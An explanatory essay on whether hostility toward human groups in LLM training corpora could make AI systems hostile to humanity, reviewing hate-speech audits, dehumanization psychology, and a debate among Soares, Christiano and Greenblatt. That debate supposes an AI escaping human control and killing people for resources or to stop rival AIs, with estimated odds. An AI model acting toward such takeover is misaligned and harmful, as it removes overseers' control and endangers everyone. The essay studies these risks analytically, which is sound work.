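# Hatred of Human Groups, Hatred of Humanity, and What AI Systems Learn from Text

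## Why it matters whom the hostility in training text is aimed at

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote, most of it on the web. Some of that text is hostile. One writer might call an ethnic group vermin, and another might call the human race a plague on the planet. Both compare people to pests, but the first writer despises a group he doesn't belong to, while the second condemns the whole species, including himself.

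Researchers build hate-detection software to catch the vermin sentence. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for such software, defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or that targets people for belonging to one. Its list of protected characteristics covers age, disability, gender identity, family status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. It fills the gap in "… are a pest" with the names of seven groups in turn and labels every version "hateful". It labels the sentence "Artists are parasites to our society" as "non-hateful", because artists are a profession and no law protects them as a group. By the same rule, the sentence about the human race is also non-hateful.

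The rule suits its purpose, which is to protect some people from others. Röttger and colleagues took their list from anti-discrimination law in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and chose their tests partly from interviews with staff of organisations that monitor online abuse. Audits of training text have the same focus. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched a sample of web pages using a list of hate terms and two detectors trained on social media and forum posts. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, placed 0.2 to 0.3% of pages in a class that covers the promotion of racial or ethnic hatred, the endorsement of terrorism and campaigns of harassment. Such detectors were not designed to find hatred of humanity, though they may still flag a rant against mankind because of its wording.

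The figures in these audits mostly measure group-directed hostility, meaning hatred, contempt or derogation of people because they belong to a particular human group. They do not measure a stance toward humanity, which is a favourable, unfavourable or indifferent attitude to human beings as a species. Some people nevertheless infer from the hatred in the text that an AI system might come to regard humans in general as enemies.

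### How a language model is made

Developers first assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text. Much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web; the version that Luccioni and Viviano sampled held 2.6 billion pages. Developers usually filter the archive before using it, removing duplicates, spam and pages with blocklisted words. Widely used corpora such as C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections of this kind.

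In pretraining, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of such predictions, the model is called a base model. It has no fixed character. It will continue a recipe if given the opening of one, and it will probably continue a racist forum post too. To predict well, it has to pick up cues about who is writing. Researchers use the word "persona" for the character or kind of speaker whose text a model is producing at a given moment.

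Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. This training strongly favours one persona, usually a polite and helpful one. It builds on whatever pretraining left in the model, and experiments are needed to find out how much of that it removes.

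### The dispute over residual kindness

The argument from hateful text grew out of a dispute about what a very powerful AI would do with people if it escaped their control. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argued that an AI with no feelings about humans would still kill them. His post starts from a line by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". Soares argued that the AI could use the energy and matter in human bodies and the rest of the biosphere. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI had no use for people's bodies. Humans who had just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than they are) might also build a rival, so the AI would have a reason to remove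 them. Horses survived the motor car in reduced numbers because some people like horses, and an AI that liked humans would likewise keep them. But Soares thought that getting an AI to like humans in the right way was almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning its goals with ours.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that an AI that took over would gain very little by killing everyone. The gain would be perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, mainly because sparing humans would slow its industrial growth by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people already spend more than that on things they hardly care about, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Christiano concluded that even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh the gain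 from using them as material. Elsewhere in the debate he gave reasons to expect this preference to be kind. Humans, the only intelligent species we know of, care slightly about weaker creatures, and developers train AI systems to imitate humans and to behave kindly. The term residual kindness fits his idea that an AI might keep some small care for humans from its training on human text, though its goals are otherwise not ours.

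Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. His argument about resources did not favour kindness, since a tiny wish to see humans dead would be just as decisive as a tiny wish to see them live. One danger he listed was that AI systems "may just not like humans very much".

Soares answered that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. Two years later he and Yudkowsky developed the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the right kind of care is a narrow target. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards until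 someone wished for the end of the world. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. It might keep humans but edit them, much as people would edit the cruelty out of nature if they could. The essay *Niceness is unnatural* questions where an AI's kindness would come from, since there are many ways to do what niceness did for our ancestors without being nice.

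Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that predicting people makes a system resemble them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* gives the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar would say, while staying sober herself. If she got drunk, she would start to confuse one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse, so a trainer who kept adjusting her brain for accuracy would remove the drunkenness. People often predict another person's anger by feeling a little of it themselves, but that works because their brains are built alike, and a language model is not built like a brain. On this view, a model can produce any amount of kind text without being kind.

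The third reply in the debate is that human attitudes may pass from text to model, but kindness is only one of them. One participant objected to Christiano that human kindness depends on whom people count as part of their group and can fall to nothing outside it, so a system trained to emulate any human mind could end up anywhere between Buddha and Stalin. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in a footnote that, unless something biased an AI toward the preferences people speak well of, it would come to care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven.

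### From hateful text to a hostile machine

Set out step by step, the reply becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Web text contains a great deal of hostility toward human groups.
2. Hostility toward human groups is evidence of hostility toward humans in general.
3. Language models take on the attitudes in the text they learn from.
4. So a language model may be hostile to humanity.

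It is well established that web text contains hostility toward people, on many pages but in a small share of the total. Even a small share could matter if Christiano is right that tiny preferences could decide whether a powerful AI spares us. But the hostility would have to affect the model's motives, and it would have to be aimed at humans as such rather than at particular groups.

The claim that models take on the attitudes in their text could mean that a model can write hateful text when prompted, that it slips into hateful text unprompted, or that it pursues hateful ends when it acts with tools and without supervision. The conclusion requires something close to the third, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The actress argument applies to all but the weakest version of the claim, and it applies equally to hatred and kindness. Anyone who uses it to dismiss residual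 kindness therefore cannot assume that the same text passes on hatred, and anyone who expects kindness to survive training must explain why contempt would not. Post-training is part of the explanation, since developers reward kind answers and penalise contemptuous ones. Even if the actress argument is right, a system that plays a hostile character while controlling real equipment can do real damage.

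The least examined claim is that hostility toward groups is evidence of hostility toward humans in general. Some of its appeal comes from an ambiguity, since a person who hates one ethnic group hates some humans but does not necessarily hate humans in general. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis when we would expect it more if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. So the hatred in a corpus is evidence of a general hostility to humans only if people who thought well of humankind would have written less of it. That may be true, and psychologists have data on the question, but an audit of the corpus cannot settle it. Without this link, the premises about text and models support at most the conclusion that a model will despise some groups.

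### Three attitudes and their consequences

If an AI system had great power over people's lives, how it used that power would depend a good deal on which of three attitudes it held.

A system that learned contempt for particular groups would harm people selectively. It might refuse some people work, medicine or protection, give them less of whatever it controls, or help others attack them. In the worst case it would assist in a genocide or carry one out. People outside the despised groups might notice little, and some would gain. Because the harm is uneven, testers can look for it by changing the names or religions in a request and comparing the answers.

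Hostility to humanity would put everyone in danger, and comparing how a system treats different groups would not reveal it, since the system would treat them all alike. It would also defeat Christiano's reason for some hope, which was that even a small preference for human survival might save people because sparing them would take few resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a wish to kill people as a separate cause of death. He suggests that training could produce such a wish because humans are highly salient in it, so a system might latch on to some preference about them. He thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Given an AI takeover, he puts the chance that this cause leads to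 mass death at about 8%, and to extinction at about 4%.

Indifference would harm people as a side effect, as Soares described. It is also the attitude that a small amount of care could most easily correct. Greenblatt guesses that there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have some slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared a little itself or because another party would reward it for sparing them. He allows about a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail, for instance because rival AIs were racing and none could accept the delay. Together, these guesses give roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He calls these estimates low-effort and very speculative, and they are best read as a ranking, with indifference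 well above active hatred as a cause of death. Christiano thinks that complete indifference is possible, but less likely to kill us than war between AI systems, the violence of the takeover itself, or preferences that conflict with our survival.

A system could also have no feeling about humanity as a whole but have absorbed from human text a slight kindness toward some groups and none toward others. Sparing people would still take it almost no effort or resources, so that slight kindness would decide who lived. The contempt for groups in the training text would then matter a great deal, even though the system was not hostile to humanity.

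## What audits of training text count as hate

Pretraining corpora are too large to read in full, so researchers audit a random sample of pages. They define what counts as hateful, then run a detector over the sample. The detector may be a list of offensive words, a small model trained on labelled posts, or a large language model prompted with the definition. The researchers report the share of pages it flags, which depends on the definition and the detector as well as on the corpus.

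### The first percentages

Luccioni and Viviano's 2021 audit used 1% of the files in the Common Crawl snapshot of November and December 2020, which left 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language. Two trained detectors, HateSonar and DELIMIT, flagged 4.02% and 5.24% of the pages, and a list of hate terms from the public collection Hatebase flagged 6.38%.

The percentages are similar, but the detectors flagged different instances of hate speech, and the Hatebase figure depends on a threshold. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page only if it contained at least three listed terms, because a single term is often harmless. Requiring only one term would have raised the share to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. They read some of the flagged pages but did not measure how many were actually hateful. Their percentages, now mainly of historical interest, show the share of pages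 with wording typical of hateful posts.

The six flagged texts printed as examples all insult named groups: Jews, white people, Arabs, Black people, Asians and gay men. Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against specific ethnic groups. HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common quality filter, which scores each page by how well a model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, predicts it. Developers can drop the pages that the model predicts worst. The filter removed a lot of sexual content but little of the hate, which can easily pass if it is fluent and well spelled. In the third of pages with the best scores, DELIMIT still flagged 5.77%, slightly more than in the whole sample.

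### Correcting a share for the detector's mistakes

Mendu and colleagues used a finer-grained detector, OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, to check a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb for five kinds of harm. The model labeled each page safe, topical or toxic for each kind. A page is toxic only if it promotes the harm. A page that discusses the harm without promoting it, such as an encyclopedia article on race riots, is topical.

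| Corpus | Toxic, all five kinds | Hate and violence, toxic | Hate and violence, topical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Toxic hate and violence make up a small part of all toxic content, which in Common Crawl is mostly sexual. Mendu and colleagues also mention toxic shares of 0.45% for C4 and 0.29% for FineWeb without naming a category. The 0.45% cannot be C4's share of hate and violence, which their table puts at 0.3%. In all three corpora, pages about hatred and violence outnumber pages that promote them, by about six to one in Common Crawl and nearly twelve to one in FineWeb.

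The hate figure for Common Crawl is about a twentieth of the lowest figure from 2021, but this is poor evidence that the web became cleaner. The 2021 detectors were trained on short posts and reacted to wording, whereas GPT-4 Omni had to judge whether a page promoted hatred. The detectors could flag a news story that quotes a racist speech, while GPT-4 Omni could classify the same story as topical.

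GPT-4 Omni also makes mistakes, which Mendu and colleagues measured on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. For toxic hate and violence, its precision (the share of flagged pages that deserved the flag) was 0.73, and its recall (the share of deserving pages that it flagged) was 0.61. For sexual content, precision was 0.89 and recall was 0.87, so it recognised hate much less reliably than sexual content.

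With both numbers one can correct a reported share:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

The 0.3% flagged in the million FineWeb pages is 3,000 pages. If 73% of those are flagged correctly, 2,190 are toxic. If those are only 61% of all the toxic pages, there are about 3,590 in total, or 0.36%. The same calculation raises the Common Crawl share from 0.2% to 0.24%. Both corrected shares are about a fifth higher than the reported ones because missed pages outnumber false alarms.

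This correction is rough because the test set does not resemble the web. Mendu and colleagues used a deliberately broad prompt to narrow a million pages to some 50,000 that might be harmful. They drew most of the test pages from those by stratified sampling, taking a set number from each category so that rare ones were well represented. As a result, 43 of the 491 test pages, nearly 9%, were toxic hate pages.

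Precision depends on the mix of pages. On the test set, GPT-4 Omni must have caught about 26 of the 43 hate pages and wrongly flagged about 10 of the other 448, or 2.2%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 22,000 of a million FineWeb pages, but it flagged only 3,000 in total. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary web pages than of the test pages, which included reports of hateful statements that confused it. That raises precision on FineWeb, but hate pages are also far rarer there, which lowers it, so it could be higher or lower than 0.73.

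The recall figure also rests on only 43 pages. With sampling error alone, the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.76, which would put the corrected FineWeb share between 0.29% and 0.48%. The second decimal place therefore means little, but probably well under 1% of pages in these corpora promote hatred or violence as Mendu and colleagues define them.

### Audits from 2026

The most recent audit looked only for extremist speech, a narrower kind of text. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train the OLMo language models. They drew 200,000 documents and used four language models to assess each one against three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn democracy. The terrorism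 scholar Alex Schmid lists traits of extremist politics, such as fanaticism and a readiness to use violence against opponents. J. M. Berger, who also studies extremism, defines it as the belief that the success or survival of one's in-group requires hostile action against an out-group. A person's in-group is the group they count themselves part of, and an out-group is any other.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of definition. Under Berger's definition, Google's Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents and Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356. Llama flagged only 1,262 when told to accept any document that met at least one of the three definitions. This is inconsistent, since the broader test should flag at least as many documents, and Nikolaev and Mattheis set Llama's results aside as unreliable. They had another model recheck every document that the four models had flagged, and it confirmed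 217 of the 390 that Gemma had flagged under the combined definitions.

Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed texts closely. She classed ten as extremist, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing, and six as hate speech without an extremist narrative. The rest included news stories, violent or highly partisan writing, and local political arguments that she could not place without more context. Since roughly half of these texts were extremist or hateful, the two authors estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 documents are extremist or hateful, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about five billion documents apart from computer code, so this rate implies some 2.5 million such documents. Even if they had overcounted tenfold, Dolma would still contain hundreds of thousands.

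The middle step of the estimate is uncertain. Sixteen texts out of 30 is compatible with a true proportion between about 35% and 71%, and Gemma selected all 30. Nikolaev and Mattheis had no practical way to search the rejected documents for missed cases, so they call their figure a lower bound. Their estimate of one in 2,000, or 0.05%, is at most a quarter of the share of toxic hate and violence that Mendu and colleagues reported, but the two audits counted different things in different corpora.

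Developers use the same kinds of detectors to clean their data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) sorts the filters described in 55 papers on language models and their training data into eight types. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a regional origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One of the flagged sentences they would have kept described how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The 88.5% cannot be applied to the whole web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately. The filters also let through much explicit hate speech, so their mistakes can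 make a reported share of hate too high or too low.

Some of the mistakes depend on which group a sentence mentions. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs from Hatebase caught 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

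### How researchers detect dehumanizing language

Dehumanization means thinking or speaking of people as less than fully human, for example as animals or machines. The sentence about the human race likens people to pests, so one might expect research on dehumanization to cover contempt for the species. Psychologists and philosophers dispute what happens in the mind of someone who dehumanizes people, but computational researchers study the signs of it in language.

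*A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) describes an influential framework that Julia Mendelsohn, Yulia Tsvetkov and Dan Jurafsky published in 2020. The method starts from a dictionary of 20,000 English words that people have rated for pleasantness and power. Unpleasant words used to describe a group suggest that the writers view it negatively. Words that suggest weakness may show that the writers deny the group agency, the capacity to decide and act for itself.

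The three researchers used word vectors to measure moral disgust and comparisons with vermin. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word occurs, so words from similar contexts have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of words for vermin and measured the cosine of the angle between this average and the vector for a group's name. A value near 1 means that the name and the vermin words occur in much the same contexts. The framework needs the name of a target to produce any result. The researchers used it to identify dehumanized groups in articles from the *New York Times*.

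Engelmann and colleagues applied the method to a new dataset of 565,304 paragraphs from political forums archived by Common Crawl and from film and television subtitles. They selected the paragraphs by keyword, so neither source was sampled randomly. Each paragraph had to contain at least one word from five lists, which covered religious groups, ethnic groups, sexual minorities, moral disgust and animals. The lists include "muslim", "immigrant", "filth" and "cockroach" but no word for humankind.

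In these paragraphs the words "african", "mexican" and "chinese", among others, lay closer to animal words than "american" did. This is weaker evidence of contempt than it sounds, because one of the examples that Engelmann and colleagues print is a plea for compassion, which says that cruelty is the same whether the victim is a chicken or a malnourished member of an ethnic group.

They also labelled 918 passages by hand. A passage counted as dehumanizing if it showed at least one of five features: a negative evaluation of a target group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor, or the treatment of a person as an object. The two annotators agreed on 55 positive cases, and about 42% of those were animal metaphors. A detector trained on the labels reached a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.55. It flagged about 8% of the large collection, which contains only forum posts and film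 dialogue chosen by keyword, so the figure does not estimate the share of dehumanizing text on the web.

The animal-metaphor criterion does not require a group. One of the sample sentences for annotators calls all men stupid sheep, and a passage calling all humans parasites could probably have qualified too. But in about 0.5% of cases, writers dehumanized themselves, and the annotators marked those passages "Not Sure" because intent to harm was hard to establish. Someone who despises the human race normally includes himself, so the same doubt about intent would apply to him.

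Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, studied metaphors for immigrants in 400,000 American tweets. They scored each tweet for seven concepts, including water, vermin, parasites and war. For one part of the score, a language model picked out metaphorical words. The researchers divided the number of these words by a logarithm of the tweet's length, so that one metaphor counts for more in a short tweet. A six-word tweet with one water metaphor gets 1 ÷ ln 7, or about 0.51, for this part. The other part measured how closely the whole tweet resembled example sentences such as "they flood in", so the method could detect metaphors that no single word expressed.

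The scores matched people's judgements moderately well, though those people often disagreed about what was a metaphor. Conservatives used these metaphors more than liberals overall. Among liberals, however, more extreme authors used more metaphors of animals, vermin and parasites, and tweets with such metaphors drew more retweets.

The vermin metaphor treats a country as the host of an infestation, and Mendelsohn and Budak list "plague the country" among its phrases. The sentence about the human race has the same structure, with the planet as the host, so their method might well give it a high vermin score. But it would never have been scored, because the collection included only tweets that contained a word such as "immigration" or "undocumented".

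### Whom the definitions allow as a target

Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, reviewed 492 datasets, published up to March 2022, built to train detectors of hateful communication. Like *HateCheck*, they define hateful communication by the target's membership in a social group, but they don't limit the attributes that identify such a group to a fixed list. Of these datasets, 314 specify at least one kind of target.

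Race appears in 38% of all the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Another 21% have targets that Yu and colleagues class as "other", such as celebrities and students. To study the texts themselves, they compiled keywords under eleven headings, with none for humanity: age, body, class, disability, gender, nationality, organisations, politics, race, religion and sexuality. Audits of image datasets also look for particular groups. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched the captions of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million web images, for terms such as "Latina" and "Desi", and found that about 28% and 34% of the matches, respectively, also contained words such as "porn".

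The table runs the two sentences about pests through these definitions and procedures.

| Test | "This ethnic group is vermin" | "The human race is a plague on the planet" |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: denigrates people as members of a social group | Hateful | Not hateful, unless humankind counts as a social group |
| Mendu and colleagues: promotes racial or ethnic hatred, terrorism or harassment | Toxic | Not toxic as it stands |
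| Nikolaev and Mattheis: hatred of an out-group | Hate speech | Not hate speech, since the writer belongs to the target |
| Engelmann and colleagues: one of five dehumanizing features | Dehumanizing | Possibly dehumanizing, but the sentence contains none of their keywords |
| Mendelsohn and Budak: metaphors in tweets about immigration | Counts if the group is immigrants | Outside the collection |

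A few of these answers are open to interpretation. A determined reader could add species to Yu and colleagues' open list, though they report no dataset that does. The British government's definition of extremism doesn't mention groups, and a manifesto for human extinction might meet it, because killing everyone would destroy everyone's rights. The sentence about a plague probably wouldn't meet it, because it contains only condemnation.

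Detectors are less strict than the definitions in the table. In 178 of the datasets that Yu and colleagues reviewed, researchers labelled content as hateful without naming a target, and a model trained on such data can learn to flag insults in general. An auditor using such a model might count a rant against mankind as hate speech, along with attacks on Jews or Muslims, but would probably miss a calm essay arguing that the Earth would be better off without people.

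The audits therefore neither find hostility to humanity nor rule it out. Misanthropic pages may be among the flagged ones, where nothing distinguishes them, or among the more than 99% that Mendu and colleagues did not class as toxic hate and violence. Auditors could look for them with the same procedure if they wrote a definition of hatred directed at humankind and had people label enough examples to measure precision and recall. They would also have to count favourable pages, because the existing audits record only hostile or otherwise harmful text. Two corpora with the same share of hateful pages could differ greatly in how much affection for human beings they contain.

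## Dehumanization and the value it gives to being human

A writer who calls an ethnic group vermin despises that group, but he may also value being human, because the comparison degrades people only if being human is worth something. By that reasoning, some of the most hateful text in a corpus would be evidence that its writers think well of humanity. Whether this is right depends on what people are doing when they dehumanize others, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about that.

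### What people deny when they dehumanize

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam complained that most writers on the subject never explained what the victims lose. He distinguished two meanings of humanness. Uniquely human traits, such as self-control, refinement, moral sense and higher reasoning, set people apart from other animals. Human nature traits, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own, are typical of people whether or not other animals have them, as wings are typical of birds although bats have them too. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked people to rate personality traits on both kinds of humanness. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

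In what Haslam calls animalistic dehumanization, someone denies people uniquely human traits and sees them as animals. It goes with disgust and contempt, and it places the victims below the speaker. Mechanistic dehumanization denies people the traits of human nature, so they seem like cold, interchangeable objects or robots. It goes with indifference, and Haslam describes its victims as distant rather than low. His main examples come from medicine and technology. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) cites an Italian study in which participants denied uniquely human traits to Haitians and human nature traits to Japanese people. Each denial predicted less willingness to help that country's earthquake victims.

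The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues studied a milder form of dehumanization, which they called infrahumanization. They separated primary emotions such as fear and excitement, which people think animals share, from secondary emotions such as compassion, embarrassment and bitterness, which people think only humans feel. Their participants attributed more secondary emotions to their own group than to an out-group, but not more primary ones. They attributed less bitterness to the out-group as well as less compassion, so the researchers concluded that dislike could not explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared between groups at peace, such as French-speaking and Flemish-speaking Belgians.

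That conclusion now looks less secure. Carl Bunce and colleagues reported in 2025 that 95.5% of the studies in the ten most cited papers on infrahumanization had confounded how human an emotion is with how prosocial it is, meaning how much it inclines people to treat others well. Guilt and remorse, for example, are prosocial as well as human, so people who credit their own group with more of them may just think their group is nicer.

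### The "Ascent of Man" scale

Studies of emotions and traits infer dehumanization, but Kteily and colleagues asked people about it directly. They showed participants the "Ascent of Man", a popular picture of five silhouettes that runs from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human, and had them rate how "evolved" the average member of each of 13 groups was on a slider from 0 to 100. The picture gets evolution wrong, as two of the researchers acknowledge in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Conversation With Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau*, but it matches what laypeople mean by advancement.

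In the first study, 172 Americans rated Europeans and Japanese people about level with Americans. They rated Mexican immigrants about 8 points lower, Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14.0 points lower. The instructions included the statement that some people "seem no different than lower animals", which could seem to invite low ratings. But another 96 Americans who saw no instructions gave nearly the same ratings, averaging 91 for Americans and 77.5 for Muslims. Ratings of Muslims varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Many people probably rated Muslims about as high as anyone else, while some rated them far lower.

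The ratings also predicted what people would do. In another study of 130 Americans, those who rated Arabs further below Americans gave them a smaller share of visas and felt less sympathy for an Arab teenager whom the police took away for a theft while sending his white accomplice home. They also gave less of a 50-cent bonus to civilian victims of drone strikes relative to victims of the Boston Marathon bombings. The results for visas and sympathy held after the researchers controlled for how coldly each person felt toward Arabs. When 57 of the participants returned four months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.60.

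In both studies, people who agreed with statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups" tended to dehumanize others more. Blatant dehumanization also rose immediately after attacks such as the Boston bombings, while subtle dehumanization did not. Because it rose after attacks by members of one group, blatant dehumanization probably reflects relations between groups more than a settled view of humanity.

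The scale could hardly detect contempt for all of humanity. Kteily and colleagues calculate dehumanization as the rating of Americans minus the rating of the other group, so an American who moved every slider to the ape, including the one for Americans, would score zero. The researchers got the same main results from the raw ratings, but on those ratings the same person would appear to have extreme contempt for Arabs. Like the audits of web text, the scale was built to find contempt for groups, and it rests on the assumption that the modern human stands at the top.

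### An inference from the insult

The ranking of humans above other animals gives the vermin insult its force, and it suggests an argument about the people who use it:

1. Calling a group vermin degrades it only if being human ranks far above being vermin.
2. So a writer who tries to degrade a group in this way ranks being human highly.
3. A writer who ranks being human highly does not hold the human species in contempt.
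4. So dehumanizing text is evidence against contempt for the species in its author.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues in *Real Dehumanization* (2025) that social animals need inhibitions against killing members of their own community, and that in humans these inhibitions extend to outsiders. He thinks people have developed ways to switch them off, including drugs, rituals, long-range weapons and the belief that the enemy is subhuman. This account supports the argument because people would not need that belief if the sight of another human being did not restrain them.

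The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Someone who thinks all people are a plague has little reason to single out one people, so we would expect the claim that one people is a plague more from someone who thinks his own people are what humans ought to be. But each step before the conclusion is open to challenge.

### How highly being human has to rank

Animal comparisons are often compliments. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, by the psychologist Harriet Over (2019), gives the examples of Richard the Lionheart and toddlers whose parents call them little monkeys. Propagandists in Rwanda compared Tutsis to snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on a flag to represent themselves. Repeatedly calling a people dolphins or pandas would be bizarre but not very offensive, although these animals are no more human than rats. Over concludes that "rat"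 hurts because people associate rats with disease, contamination and threat. Propagandists could achieve much of the same effect with "enemy" or "criminal". They may favour "louse" because it implies that someone is at once threatening, dirty, low and indistinguishable from the rest of their kind.

If Over is right, a writer who thinks poorly of human beings can still insult people by comparing them to lice, as long as the writer thinks even worse of lice.

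There is evidence that losing human status hurts in its own right, at least when it happens to one's own group. *They See Us as Less Than Human*, by Kteily and Hodson, reports ten studies with 3,440 participants. People who believed that another group dehumanized them dehumanized that group in return, which led to aggression toward it. This effect was distinct from that of believing that the other group was merely prejudiced against them. So people value their own standing as humans, though the finding does not show that they value the standing of humans in general.

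The mechanistic form supports the argument even less. An employer who treats workers as interchangeable parts may never have considered whether a person ranks above a machine. Text written with that attitude suggests indifference to the people it describes, and its author could be indifferent to everyone else too.

So the opening premise holds only in a weaker form. The vermin insult conflicts with the view that all humans are vermin, since it would then distinguish nobody, but it is compatible with a low opinion of people in general.

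### Whether haters believe that their victims are subhuman

The next step assumes that writers who use the insult mean it. Kate Manne, a philosopher at Cornell University, doubts that they usually do. Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, uses "humanism" for the view that people commit atrocities because they fail to see their victims as fellow human beings, and would find cruelty hard if they did. She accepts that this sometimes happens but thinks philosophers have greatly overstated it. Soldiers in a genocide often rape women of the other group en masse, and in her view such acts show that the victims seem "human, all too human" to them. In a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *How human are the dehumanised?*, she explains that recognition need not bring kindness, because a being who can reason and judge can also coerce, manipulate, humiliate or shame you.

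Over found the same thing in propaganda. Nazi writers called Jews criminals, murderers and traitors, words that apply only to humans. Hermann Esser's *The Jewish World Plague* (1939) compares Jews to weeds and worms, but it also accuses them of theft, begging and fraud. Perpetrators humiliate their victims, force them to watch others die and kill some of them in public as a warning, none of which would make sense if they saw their victims as rats. Over also points out that a lack of human qualities does not expose a creature to harm, since parents are devoted to their babies, who have no refinement and few complex beliefs.

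Smith accepts that perpetrators recognise their victims as human, but he thinks they see them as wholly subhuman at the same time. When we look at a person, we automatically see a human being. But we also defer to experts, as when we believe a physicist who tells us that a solid chair is mostly empty space. If people we trust tell us that some group only looks human, we may end up with two incompatible pictures of the same people. This combination disturbs us in the way that a werewolf does and a wolf does not. In Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, Smith insists that he means "subhuman" literally.

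Smith would take Esser's mixed list as an example of the contradiction he describes, while Over would take it as a sign that Esser knew his targets were human. Smith traces his disagreement with Manne to two ways of interpreting behaviour. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we understand others by assuming that their beliefs are coherent and rational, while Freud thought that contradictory beliefs coexist in the mind. Smith says that Manne leans toward Davidson and that he leans toward Freud.

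Almost any propaganda would fit a theory that perpetrators see their victims as both human and subhuman, so propaganda alone cannot confirm it. Smith therefore relies on testimony from perpetrators and victims. Over notes that some perpetrators have told interviewers they did not see their victims as human. This is real evidence, but the claim also gives a killer an obvious excuse.

Smith takes "less than human" to mean having less intrinsic value than human beings. Anyone who dehumanizes a group in his sense therefore values human beings more than that group, so the second step of the argument is true by definition. If Manne and Over are right, a propagandist may only be exploiting his readers' disgust, and we would still not know how he himself ranks humans and animals. His text would then be better evidence of his audience's values than of his own.

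### The replies to Over

*Perspectives on Psychological Science* published Over's paper in 2021 with four replies, one of them by Smith. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, objected that she was attacking a "straw man". They argued that people see others as lacking humanness to varying degrees, so a propagandist can credit his victims with cunning and still dehumanize them by denying them warmth or civility. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, welcomed her questions but also thought her challenges applied mainly to an exaggerated version of the research. They proposed treating humanity as a category organised around a prototype, a typical or ideal example.

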